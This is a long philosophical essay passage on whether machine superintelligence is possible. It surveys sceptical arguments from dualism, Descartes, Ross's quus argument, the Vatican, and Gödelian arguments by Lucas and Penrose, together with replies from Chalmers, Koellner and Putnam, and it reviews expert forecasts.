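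No human could pass this test, because nobody speaks every language, let alone the private language of every household. By the same definition, then, no person has general intelligence. The essay also describes how a machine could pass. A system of universal surveillance, with implants in people's brains, would learn every private game as soon as the players did. The essayist finds this prospect horrible, but it would still make passing the test possible.

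After readers objected, the author reconsidered in a second essay for The Hinternet, suggesting that people who believe in AGI should define it as a system "capable in principle of learning" any intellectual task that a human could do. Such a system would not have to know Karakalpak already, as long as it could work out the grammar and learn to communicate, as a human linguist might. The author also admitted to having let the word "intellectual" drop out of the original definition, which is why the first essay's examples included the twins and the lovers.

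After these changes, little remained of the claim that AGI is impossible. The author still held that technologists have too narrow an idea of what people do, that most of what we want from language is emotional contact, and that exchanging information is a late and specialised use of it. This may well be true, but it is a complaint about how we see ourselves. A person could accept all of it and still expect machines to outperform us at every intellectual task.

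### How common is outright denial?

Some sceptics deny outright that computer programs can think. According to a 2024 essay on the Oxford University Press blog, attributing human thought or understanding to programs is "simply a category mistake". A category mistake means treating something as a kind of thing it could not be, as when a child asks what colour Tuesday is. On this view more computing power "makes no difference", so the objection would hold even if engineers had unlimited resources. But the essay allows that faster and more complex computation could be dangerous, and a program might outdo everyone at designing drugs or planning wars whether or not we call what it does thinking. Searle's objection is also to the idea that programs think.

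Landgrebe and Smith go further and deny that machines could match human performance. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argue that no feasible amount of computation could produce human-like intelligence through machine learning. Some specialists have therefore made serious arguments that people could not build such a machine.

It is harder to establish how many specialists agree with them. The closest thing to a head count comes from the 26 articles in a symposium on Chalmers's 2010 paper. Chalmers sorted them roughly by their attitude to a "singularity", his term for an intelligence explosion. About four wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that one is likely, eleven or so leaned that way or discussed the idea sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical, and about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical. His lists leave out one article, by the philosopher Richard Brown,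 which is mainly about consciousness.

Chalmers was counting opinions about whether an intelligence explosion is likely. Even a wholehearted sceptic about that could think superintelligence possible, and Chalmers's summaries suggest that few of the seven sceptics ruled it out. Plotnitsky and Aleksander doubted that AI would come soon. Greenfield, Heylighen and Nunn doubted that AI would include everything intelligence needs. If engineers can supply what is missing, that is a doubt about method rather than possibility. McDermott came closer to denying that superintelligence is possible, and only Bringsjord argued that AI can never reach even the human level.

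The mild sceptics were even further from denying that superintelligence is possible. The economist Robin Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, and Hanson thought that this trend and cultural development would raise intelligence just as far anyway. Chalmers replied that a gain of ninety IQ points in three hundred years would not make anyone superintelligent. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that we probably live in a computer simulation, and that its creators are likely to destroy us before we become intelligent enough to threaten them. Dennett's only concrete objection was that any measure of intelligence we devise will be biased towards human abilities.

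So at most one or two of the 26 articles denied that superintelligence is possible. This is only a rough guide to opinion, because the contributors were not a random sample and Chalmers was summarising his own critics.

The best-known denial by AI researchers is one sentence in a September 2016 report for AI100, the Stanford project that Russell criticised. The panel of seventeen that published the report included the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. The report's overview, which AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) reproduces, describes frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels as fictional and states that there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

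Russell quotes this sentence accurately, both in his article and in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) reprints the passage from the book. Russell compares the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they have always known there will never be a cure for cancer. He complains that the report gives "no arguments or evidence whatever" for the claim, and suspects that the panel's members were uniting to defend their field against what they saw as attacks.

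But his paraphrase is stronger than the original. He has the panel saying that "human-level or superhuman AI is impossible". The panel wrote "probably", and its sentence is about superhuman robots, not human-level AI. The sentence was also an aside in a report about how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. The seventeen authors may have meant it literally, or they may only have wanted to reassure readers alarmed by films. They gave no reasons for it in either case, so it does not count as a serious denial for the purpose of testing the popular claim, however eminent they were.

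Russell wrote that sceptics about the risks of AI "have not even tried to explain" why superintelligent systems will never be developed. That may be true of the researchers he had in mind, but Bringsjord had tried to explain this in the symposium seven years earlier. Bringsjord also directs an AI laboratory, so the 2016 report was probably not the first time a serious AI researcher had publicly made such a claim.

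### What forecasts can tell us

Sceptics far more often doubt that superintelligence will come soon than deny that it is possible. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell treats this argument separately from the claim that superintelligence is impossible. He replies that if astronomers found that a large asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069, we would not wait until 2068 to do something about it.

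Predicted dates have changed a great deal since Chalmers's original 2010 paper, which allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive. He later explained that he did so to make his premises more plausible. At the Brooklyn event in 2019, he said that AI would not reach general human intelligence in the next twenty years, but that it might this century. He expected superintelligence to take more than fifty years, which would put it after 2069.

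The newest large survey of experts, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), is more definite. Members of a standing panel of experts gave a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If this does happen before 2100, the panel's median estimate of when was 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, was 2047.

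We should be careful about comparing these figures with Chalmers's, because his "within centuries" was a deliberately cautious outer limit and the survey gives a best guess. The survey also sets a harder target. Chalmers's human-level AI only has to match an average person, but the survey's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even so, experts now estimate that the harder target will be met well within this century.

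Over the same period, the debate about whether it is possible hardly changed. If Penrose is right that the brain works by processes no computer can reproduce, this was already true in 2010, and a change in the median forecast does not affect it. Building a machine that reached the human level would prove that such machines are possible, but missed deadlines, however many, would not prove them impossible.

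A low probability of arrival before 2100 is therefore a different thing from a claim of impossibility. The relation between them is simple:

P(built by 2100) = P(possible) × P(built by 2100, if possible)

Two people can make the same forecast about superintelligence and still disagree about whether it is possible. Suppose each gives it a 2% chance of arriving by 2100. One is certain that it is possible but thinks it extremely difficult, so her 2% is 1 × 0.02. The other thinks it almost certainly impossible but is sure that people would build it by 2100 if it were possible, so his 2% is 0.02 × 1. To find out which view a sceptic holds, we have to ask for reasons as well as a forecast.

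A high forecast is more informative. AGI can't exist by 2100 unless it is possible, so someone who gives it an 80% chance of existing by then must, to be consistent, give at least an 80% chance that it is possible. This inference is not quite exact for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, because the institute asked about agreement among experts, who might be mistaken. But the median expert is still committed to thinking that AGI is probably possible. The remaining 20% covers every other outcome: AGI might arrive after 2100, people might ban it or lose interest, a catastrophe might intervene, the panel might fail to agree, or AGI might be impossible.

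A low forecast comes closer to a denial as the period it covers gets longer. Someone who gives human-level AI a 1% chance by 2100 may just think the work is slow. Someone who gives it a 1% chance in the next million years, even if civilisation survives and people keep trying, needs a different reason, and the most obvious is that something makes it impossible.

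## Would an immaterial mind rule it out?

The oldest reason for thinking that no machine could match us is that people have immaterial minds and machines don't. If thinking is the work of a soul, no arrangement of matter alone could think. Whether this would rule out superintelligence depends on what the soul does. Lacking a soul would be a serious obstacle if people need one to speak and solve problems, but if the soul only turns clever behaviour into real thought, a machine without one would not be prevented from behaving more cleverly than we do.

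### Descartes's two tests

In *Discourse on the method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes imagined machines that looked and acted like living things. He took animals to be machines, so he thought nobody could tell a mechanical monkey with the right organs from a real one. But he thought there were two ways to tell a machine in human form from a real person.

The first was language. Descartes could imagine a machine that uttered words, even in response to what someone did to it. It might ask what you wanted if you touched it in one place, and cry out that you were hurting it if you touched it in another. But he thought it could not vary its words to give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said, as even the dullest people can. He explained in a letter that signs count as well as speech, so deaf people who use signs pass the test. Parrots fail it, but mad people pass because what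 they say is relevant to a subject even when it is unreasonable.

The second was all-round competence. Descartes allowed that machines might do many things better than we do, as a clock measures time more accurately than we can. But he thought a machine needed a special arrangement of parts for each kind of action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion. He concluded that it was "morally impossible" for one machine to contain enough arrangements to cope with everything in life as we do. He meant that the impossibility was certain enough for practical purposes, not that the idea contained a contradiction.

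Both claims are about performance, so we can test them. The first has turned out to be false, since chatbots give relevant answers on almost any subject. Even the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, grants that AI can produce text "indistinguishable from human compositions".

The second claim is harder to judge, because no single machine can yet handle everything a person might have to do in a day, including physical work. But Descartes's reason for it, that a machine would need a separate mechanism for each action, no longer holds. A general-purpose computer can do a new kind of task by running a new program on the same circuits, and a learning system can adapt to cases its designers never considered.

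The language test treats flexible speech as proof of a soul, so anyone who trusts it must now conclude that chatbots have souls or, if they find that absurd, give up the test.

Descartes is still a counterexample to the popular claim that no thinker has seriously denied that machine superintelligence is possible. He argued that no machine could match people in every kind of task, which implies that none could far surpass them in every kind. Philosophers have thought his reasons worth answering for nearly four centuries.

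### Adding and "quadding"

Followers of the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas have an argument that makes no prediction about what machines will fail to do. The philosopher James Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, gave a modern version of it, which Edward Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, later defended. In a blog post the same year, Feser reduced it to three lines, which he called a great oversimplification:

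1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking includes adding, squaring and reasoning by the rules of logic. It is determinate if it follows one definite rule and no conflicting rule. Someone who squares 4 is following a rule that, mistakes aside, would also give the right answer for 5 or 5 million. Someone who reasons "if it is raining, the road is wet; it is raining; so the road is wet" is using a form of inference that never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Ross says that if nothing settled whether they were using that form or another that sometimes fails, there would be no real difference between valid and invalid reasoning.

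For the second premise, Ross borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who invented a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose a calculator has only ever handled numbers below 57. When someone enters 20 and 30, it shows 50, which is both 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30, and the rest of its record also fits both functions. If we then enter 68 and 57 and it shows 125, it was not computing quus, which would give 5. But another version of quus differs from addition only above a million, and another only for numbers so large that the calculator will wear out before anyone can enter them. One of Ross's versions agrees with addition for 10<sup>40</sup> years, longer than he expects the universe to last, and then gives answers one too high.

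Kripke drew the sceptical conclusion that there is no fact about which function the machine computes. Ross concludes that it computes no function at all. In his view it only simulates addition, and "adds the way puppets walk".

The obvious objection to the second premise is that the physical facts about the calculator include its circuits as well as its past answers. The circuits determine what it would have shown for sums that nobody entered. A simple adding circuit repeats one small unit for each digit, and each unit adds its digits and passes on anything to carry. To compute quus, the calculator would need extra parts that detected 57 and switched the answer to 5. An engineer could check that these parts were missing.

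This rules out any version of quus that departs from addition within the calculator's range. It doesn't rule out versions that depart from addition beyond that range, where the calculator can't give an answer. A critic can reply that the range is limited only by the calculator's size, since the same design with more units would go on adding. Ross makes the same allowance for people, who he says are really adding even though some numbers are too long for them to process. He doesn't extend it to calculators because he regards adding as a form of understanding that covers every case at once, and he thinks that circuits, however closely we examine them, fit rival functions equally well. But the dispute is about whether a physical system could have such understanding.

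Other critics argue that a system's history can determine which rule it follows when its circuits do not. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in 1990 that natural selection can settle which rule an animal follows, even for cases the animal never meets, because its ancestors succeeded by following that rule. The designer's purpose could likewise settle which rule a calculator follows, though Ross's supporters can answer that the calculator's determinacy then comes from a mind.

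Someone who rejects the first premise might say that people only simulate addition too. Ross thinks this would give up far too much, because it would mean that nobody has ever really done logic or mathematics. He also thinks the denial is self-defeating, because to deny that we ever add, we need a definite idea of adding, and having that idea is already determinate thinking.

Kripke's own use of the example is a bigger problem for Ross. Kripke asked what makes it true that a *person* meant plus and not quus, and argued that mental images, feelings and instructions to oneself settle this no better than behaviour does. An immaterial mind does not obviously help, since something would still have to make its thoughts be about plus rather than quus. Ross relies on our certainty that we add, but that certainty doesn't explain how an immaterial mind does so.

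Feser also responds to the philosopher Robert Pasnau, who accused Aquinas of confusing what a thought is about with what the thought is like. A thought about an elephant doesn't weigh several tonnes, and a thought about a perfectly definite function might likewise be a physical state that is not perfectly definite.

Whether or not these objections succeed, Ross's argument implies little about performance. The rival functions he chooses differ from addition only on inputs for which the machine will never give an answer, so the difference between adding and simulating addition never shows up in a result. He says that machines get the results we do, "perhaps even more reliably than we do", and compares them to a flight simulator, which trains pilots even though nobody in it is flying.

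For some tasks, even the word "simulation" seems wrong. In *Will AI Succeed?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2022) points out that a computer programmed to compose in the style of Bach really does write music, whether or not the music is good.

Ross denies more than Searle does, since he says that no physical process can be a thought, whether or not it runs a program. If he is right, neither a quantum computer nor brain tissue grown in a laboratory could think by physical processes alone. But his claim is only about intelligence in the mental sense.

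### What the Catholic Church denies

The Vatican draws much the same distinction. *Antiqua et Nova* accepts that AI can outdo people in many fields, particularly specialised ones such as data analysis and medical diagnosis. It reports that many researchers hope to build AGI and that some expect it to become superintelligent. It calls such possibilities hypothetical but does not say that they are impossible. It objects to using the word "intelligence" in the same way for people and machines, because in people intelligence belongs to the whole person, whereas in AI it means producing appropriate responses by whatever method. On this view, AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

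Some passages in the note do seem to imply limits on AI's performance. The Vatican says that AI is inherently limited because it is confined to a "logical-mathematical framework", and that no device working only with data can measure up to what people learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. It also cites a friend who knows the right thing to say as an example of human intelligence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes wisdom and social skills, so a machine that could never give the advice such a friend gives might not meet it.

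But the note does not clearly go that far. It says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, and that it is comparing people with current systems. Much also depends on what moral discernment means. If it means giving good advice about hard choices, we can test machines for it. If it means having a conscience and answering for one's decisions, a machine could give better advice than any priest without having it.

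Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. According to The News International's *Could AI be conscious?*, Leo has written that AI systems have no experiences or bodies, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know "from within" what love or friendship means. Drawing on an investigation by *The New York Times*, the article also reports that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, tried and failed to persuade Vatican officials to take the possibility of conscious AI seriously. Their disagreement was about consciousness, not about how well machines could perform.

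### Dualists who can accept superintelligence

For a dualist, the important question is whether the nonphysical part of the mind changes what people do. *Interactionist dualists*, including Descartes, think it does. *Property dualists* think there is no separate soul, but that brains have both physical properties and nonphysical ones, namely conscious experiences. Many of them think physical causes can fully explain our behaviour.

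If physical causes are enough to produce human behaviour, a machine that reproduced them would write the same proofs and win the same arguments as a person, whether or not it had any experiences. This is why Chalmers can be sympathetic to dualism and still argue that superintelligence is possible. But a property dualist who thinks experiences alter behaviour is, for this purpose, in the same position as an interactionist.

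Interactionism threatens the emulation argument. Suppose that when a mathematician sees how to complete a proof, her soul causes a few neurons to fire that otherwise would not have. A simulation that included every neuron but no soul would lack this influence and might never find the proof.

Even so, an interactionist who wants to show that machines cannot match us must also show that nothing people build could reproduce what the soul contributes. If the soul's nudges followed a rule, programmers could add that rule to the simulation without knowing anything about souls. If the nudges followed no pattern, they would be noise, and it is hard to see how noise could make anyone good at mathematics. The soul's contribution would therefore have to be reliably useful but impossible for any artefact to imitate. A clock keeps better time than we do without working as we do, so the interactionist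 must also show that no machine could get equally good results by another method.

Rapaport explains why the further premise is hard to establish for computers. Computability is a mathematical notion, so he thinks only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, but no comparable argument about the mind has won general acceptance. Rapaport concludes only that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI must fail, and he leaves physical limits aside. An interactionist can correctly answer that the lack of a proof does not show that the soul's contribution is computable, but this answer does not support the further premise.

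Chalmers, who doubts this strong kind of dualism, says that even if consciousness helps cause behaviour, we have little reason to think a machine could not emulate its role. But he thinks the objection should at least be noted, because we know too little about the brain and consciousness to dismiss it. Unlike Ross's argument, this objection would limit what machines could do if it were sound.

### Could a machine have a soul?

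Even if only a soul could make the necessary contribution, a machine might still match us, because it might be given a soul. Alan Turing considered this possibility in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, when discussing what he called the theological objection. According to this objection, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, so no animal or machine can think.

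Turing said that he could not accept any part of this argument, but he answered it in theological terms. He thought it seriously restricted God's omnipotence. He argued that God could give a soul to an elephant if God saw fit, perhaps along with a better brain for the soul to use, and that the same could be true of a machine. Engineers who built such machines would not be usurping God's power to create souls any more than parents are when they have children. Both would only be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

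He called this mere speculation and said that theological arguments did not much impress him, whatever they were used to support. He noted that people in Galileo's time had quoted biblical verses against the view that the Earth moves.

A believer could reply that God is able to give souls to machines but has chosen not to. Engineers could test that claim about God's decisions only by building the machine. Thomists have a stronger reply, because they think a soul is what makes a living body the kind of living thing it is. The Vatican likewise says that spirit and matter in a human being form "a single nature". On the Thomist view, God could not simply add a soul to a computer, because a computer is not a living thing. God could perhaps turn it into a living creature with a rational soul, but it would then no longer be the machine that the engineers had built.

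## Do Gödel's theorems show that minds can do what machines cannot?

If Rapaport is right, only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that computers cannot do some part of thinking. The best-known attempt at such an argument relies on two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. They show that every formal system of a certain kind cannot prove some truths about whole numbers. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that a computer is always limited to what such a system can prove, whereas people are not.

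### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving other statements from them. The rules are exact enough that a computer could check any proof. One example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial.

By Gödel's first theorem, any consistent formal system that can handle simple arithmetic has some arithmetical statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel gave every statement and every proof a number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about proofs. For any such system, he could then construct an arithmetical statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". Logicians call it the system's Gödel sentence.

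Suppose the system proved its Gödel sentence. Because checking a proof is a calculation, the system could also prove that this proof exists. But the Gödel sentence says that no such proof exists, so the system would have proved both a statement and its denial. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its Gödel sentence. Since this is what the sentence says, the sentence is true.

The second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, though a stronger system often can. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, explains that second-order arithmetic, which also covers sets of numbers, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It can't prove its own consistency, however. Third-order arithmetic can prove that second-order arithmetic is consistent but can't prove that third-order arithmetic is, and so on without end.

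### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to attack mechanism, the view that minds are machines. His argument has five steps:

1. A machine has a fixed stock of starting information and a fixed set of rules, so everything it could ever assert about arithmetic corresponds to a theorem of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can handle simple arithmetic, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence.
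3. So the machine can never produce that sentence as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and no machine is a complete model of the mind.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine as an axiom, but the improved machine would correspond to a new system with its own Gödel sentence. Programming the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever wouldn't help, because the program would need a finite rule for adding them, and the system that includes this rule has a Gödel sentence too. Lucas also considers machines that make some choices at random, for example by counting radium decays. If every random choice is between steps that the rules allow, the machine can still prove only what its system can prove.

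Turing had discussed this kind of argument in 1950 and thought that outwitting one machine was a petty triumph, since some other machine could answer the question that the first could not. Lucas replies that he wants to show that minds differ from machines, not that they are superior. He imagines a game in which his opponent proposes a particular machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas looks for something it cannot do. If Lucas can win no matter which machine his opponent chooses, no machine is equivalent to a mind.

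According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas's argument, if correct, shows that nobody could even in principle build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. But a machine can lack one of our abilities and still be far more capable than we are. Lucas admits that the question the machine cannot answer correctly is "niggling" and even trivial. He expects machines to outdo people at many things, and allows that a machine might do much better than a human mind "in nearly all respects". So even if Lucas is right, a digital computer could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, though not Good's, which allows no exceptions.

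### The missing premise

The argument goes wrong at step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person also has to know that the system is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that the system can prove this conditional statement too. So the person has not yet shown anything that the machine cannot.

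It can be very hard to tell whether a system is consistent. Koellner gives the example of adding the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the hypothesis is true, the new system proves only truths, so it is consistent. If the hypothesis is false, a long enough calculation would show this. Peano arithmetic could carry out that calculation, so the new system would contradict itself. Anyone who could see whether this system is consistent would therefore know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

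Lucas could answer that he is talking about what minds can do in principle, and that a mind with unlimited time might settle the Riemann hypothesis. But his argument requires minds to be able to recognise the consistency of any system an opponent might offer. Koellner replies that no Turing machine can tell, for every formal system, whether it is consistent, so assuming that minds can do this assumes the conclusion.

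Lucas knew that his argument depended on consistency and spent much of his paper on it. He argues that we may reasonably assert our own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules out a formal proof of consistency from inside the system, but not informal arguments for it, and we have to assume that we are consistent to think at all. Lucas can then say that the machine is consistent "provided we are", because his opponent proposed it as a model of us.

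That answer works only if we know that the machine is a model of us. The philosopher Hilary Putnam explained the difficulty in a 1995 review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*. He imagined a program that simulates an idealised mathematician and fills a book the size of the New York telephone directory. A mathematician could read every line of it and still be unable to say whether it would produce only correct proofs. She might be sure that her own methods were consistent but not know that the program described them. Putnam accused Lucas of confusing the ordinary claim that mathematicians' methods are consistent with the very complicated mathematical statement that Gödel's theorem would yield for such a program.

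Neuroscientists might one day discover which program our brains run. We could then infer that the program was consistent, since we are, and that its Gödel sentence was true. But Chalmers points out that we would be relying on observations of the brain as well as on mathematical reasoning. A machine with the same observations could reach the same conclusion without contradicting Gödel, whose theorems limit only what a system can prove from its own axioms and rules.

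As Koellner notes, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised the possibility in 1967 that we are Turing machines but cannot know which ones. This is a serious problem for Lucas's game, because the game requires his opponent to specify a machine. Someone who believes that minds are machines need only hold that some machine is equivalent to a mind, which could be true even if nobody could ever identify that machine.

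### Human mistakes

Putnam had earlier suggested to Lucas, in conversation, that people might be *inconsistent* machines. In standard logic, an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas's argument would not apply to it. Lucas replies that people try to get rid of contradictions they notice in their beliefs, and that they won't assert just anything. He compares our contradictions to the occasional malfunctions of a machine that normally works.

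Chalmers agrees with Lucas that we should not rest the case against the Gödelian argument on human inconsistency. If the argument failed only because humans are inconsistent, part of our arithmetical ability would depend on our being unreliable, which Chalmers finds implausible.

In his review, Putnam makes a different point about mistakes. Real mathematicians sometimes announce a theorem and later withdraw it, so a program that simulated them would also have to be able to withdraw statements it had asserted. Such programs exist, and he says that Gödel's theorem does not apply to them. The theorem applies to systems in which a proved statement stays proved. If a program can withdraw statements, the ones it eventually settles on need not be the theorems of any formal system. This is true even though the program follows fixed rules throughout, which was Lucas's reason for claiming that the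 theorem does apply.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. In 1951, as Koellner explains, he argued that at least one of two things must be true:

- No machine can produce exactly the mathematical statements that an idealised human mind could prove.
- Some mathematical truths are beyond the reach of any proof that a human mind could ever devise.

To see why, suppose the first statement is false, so that some machine lists exactly what an idealised mind could prove. Everything on the list is true, because a proof in this sense establishes a truth. By Gödel's first theorem, the list still leaves out some arithmetical truth. No human mind could prove that truth, because the list includes everything humans can prove. So the second statement must be true. Both statements could also be true.

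Gödel thought that each possibility counted against materialism. If no machine can match the mind, he said, the mind seems to be more than the brain, which looks like a finite machine. If there are mathematical truths we can never know, he argued, mathematics seems to exist independently of us, because a creator would know everything about its creations. Gödel believed that minds outdo all machines and that human reason can reach every mathematical truth, but he didn't think he could prove either claim. He hoped it would become possible to prove that minds are not machines once logicians had resolved certain paradoxes about truth and similar concepts.

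Koellner shows how far the arguments of Lucas and the early Penrose are from being such a proof. He uses a system called EAT, which combines axioms for arithmetic, for truth, and for what an idealised mind can prove. He is deliberately generous to his opponents. The idealised mind makes no mistakes, knows whatever follows logically from what it knows, and knows every basic truth of logic, including truths too long to write down with all the particles in the observable universe. EAT proves Gödel's disjunction. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson worked out which stronger claims about minds and machines are compatible with it:

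| Claim | Compatible with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine has the same mathematical output as the idealised mind | Yes |
| The idealised mind knows that some Turing machine has the same output | Yes |
| There is a particular Turing machine that the idealised mind knows to have the same output | No |

Lucas and Penrose needed to refute the first claim, but an argument like theirs can refute only the third. Koellner suspects that people have confused the two. Someone might still refute the first claim using assumptions that are not in EAT, but Koellner says it is hard to see what other assumptions Lucas and Penrose could have been making.

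### Penrose's second argument

Penrose revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He first argued that mathematicians do not rely on any procedure they could know to be sound, meaning it never leads to a false conclusion. Putnam and Chalmers think this claim is defensible. But mathematicians might rely on a sound procedure without being able to know it is sound.

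Penrose thinks this is implausible, because any such procedure would correspond to a system of axioms and rules, and he doubts that mathematicians could depend on a rule they could not see to be valid. Chalmers answers that the procedure might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs yes or no. Logicians can turn this into a system of axioms and rules, but one of the rules might be as complicated as the brain. We could rely on that rule all our lives and still be unable to tell by examining it whether it was valid.

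*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which Chalmers considers much more challenging because it doesn't require us to look at a system and see that it is sound. In the form in which Penrose (1996) later restated it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that a formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof open to humans.
2. Since those methods are sound, F is sound. So is F′, the system that results from adding the statement "I am F" to F.
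3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, but F′ cannot prove it.
4. Yet I have just worked out that this sentence is true by reasoning from the supposition that I am F, and F′ was supposed to capture all such reasoning.
5. So I can do something that F′ cannot, which means that I am not F.

Chalmers accepts that this leads to a contradiction but thinks Penrose blames the wrong assumption. Chalmers instead blames step 2, the assumption that we know our own methods are sound. He argues that this assumption produces a contradiction by itself, even if we are not machines.

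A mathematician who is certain that her beliefs are consistent will contradict herself when she considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If she believed it, she would also believe that she believed it, and so would contradict herself. Since she is certain that she never does that, she concludes that she does not believe the sentence. But this is what the sentence says, so she now believes it. The reasoning is the same whether her mind is a computer or a soul. Chalmers, who credits the idea to Daryl McCullough, concludes that we may well be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty.

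Penrose replies that a thinker can safely trust her own methods if they apply only to claims that a given computation will never stop. The Gödel sentence of a formal system can take this form, but "I do not believe this sentence" cannot, so Chalmers's contradiction does not arise. Penrose imagines a being that asserts all the true claims of this kind and no false ones. It could believe in its own soundness without contradiction, as long as that belief was not one of its official assertions.

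The reply shows that self-trust need not be contradictory, but not that Penrose's whole argument is valid. The argument also involves reasoning about "I am F". In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner finds that the argument requires notions of truth and provability that apply to statements that are themselves about truth and provability. Without restrictions, such notions lead to paradoxes like "this statement is false", so he uses a system called DTK, which has rules for handling them safely. He shows that Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK, and that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of Gödel's disjunction. He also gives reasons to think that no plausible change in the theory of truth would help.

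*Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2021) defends the two steps that Koellner rejects, on the ground that the statements in question can be interpreted as being about arithmetic. But this defence supports only part of the conclusion, because a formal system might still capture every arithmetical truth that people know, as long as it missed at least one non-arithmetical truth they know. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, finds that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. He constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy produces a sound argument, but he considers that argument intuitively implausible.

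Nobody has yet turned Gödel's theorems into a generally accepted proof that minds can do what machines cannot, and nobody has proved the opposite. If Koellner is right, logic alone is unlikely to settle the question.

### Physics that no computer can reproduce

Penrose still treats the mind as part of nature. He suggests that the noncomputable process in the brain takes place in microtubules, tiny tubes that help give cells their structure, and that it involves quantum gravity. Physicists do not yet have a theory of quantum gravity, which would combine quantum mechanics with gravity.

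Chalmers sees little reason to believe that minds can do what machines cannot unless Penrose's arguments from Gödel succeed. Penrose says he has other strong reasons to believe it. But according to Putnam, Penrose admits that he cannot say how his proposals would lead to a description of a physically possible brain that does what no computer can.

Even if Penrose is right, engineers might use the same physics. In an interview in Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, Penrose himself said that if we knew how to harness this feature of the physical world, we could in principle build a nonhuman, perhaps even nonbiological, device "that is genuinely intelligent". He added that it "certainly is not going to be via computing".

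Lucas similarly concedes that a sufficiently complex artefact might stop being predictable from its parts and begin to have a mind of its own. He would not call it a machine, and would say that its makers had found a way besides having children to bring minds into the world. But it would still be an artefact, and Lucas gives no reason why it could not be far more intelligent than its makers.

### Bringsjord's barrier

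Bringsjord's objection is broader than Penrose's, because he argues that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. He sorts systems by the kinds of problem they can solve, placing those equivalent to Turing machines below those that can solve problems no Turing machine can. Bringsjord's main argument, according to Chalmers, is that a system at the Turing level can never create one above it. Since ordinary AI is at the Turing level, no series of AI systems, each designing the next, could get beyond it. Bringsjord also argues that humans are already above that level, so AI cannot even match us.

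The most important of Chalmers's four replies is that intelligence is not the same as computational level. If we assume that humans are at the Turing level, then so are mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of the range of intelligence possible at that level, so a machine might be far more intelligent than Einstein without solving any problem that a Turing machine cannot.

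Chalmers next replies that a system at the Turing level might be able to build something above it. Computability theory limits what a machine can produce from its own resources and digital inputs, but not what it can make out of other things. A computer can't produce uranium by calculating, but it could control a uranium mine. Similarly, if nature contains noncomputable processes, a computer with robotic arms could assemble a device that uses them.

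Chalmers also sees little reason to believe Bringsjord's claim that humans are above the Turing level, because Bringsjord has defended it elsewhere with arguments from Gödel, which Chalmers rejects. Chalmers adds that if some natural process puts humans above that level, engineers might use the same process in an artefact.

The first reply does not help if Bringsjord is right about humans, because a computer could not then do some things that we can, however much more intelligent it was than a mouse. But Bringsjord would still need to show that those things matter in enough fields to keep a computer from outdoing us in nearly all of them, and that no one could build another kind of machine that could do them.

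### What new proofs by machines can settle

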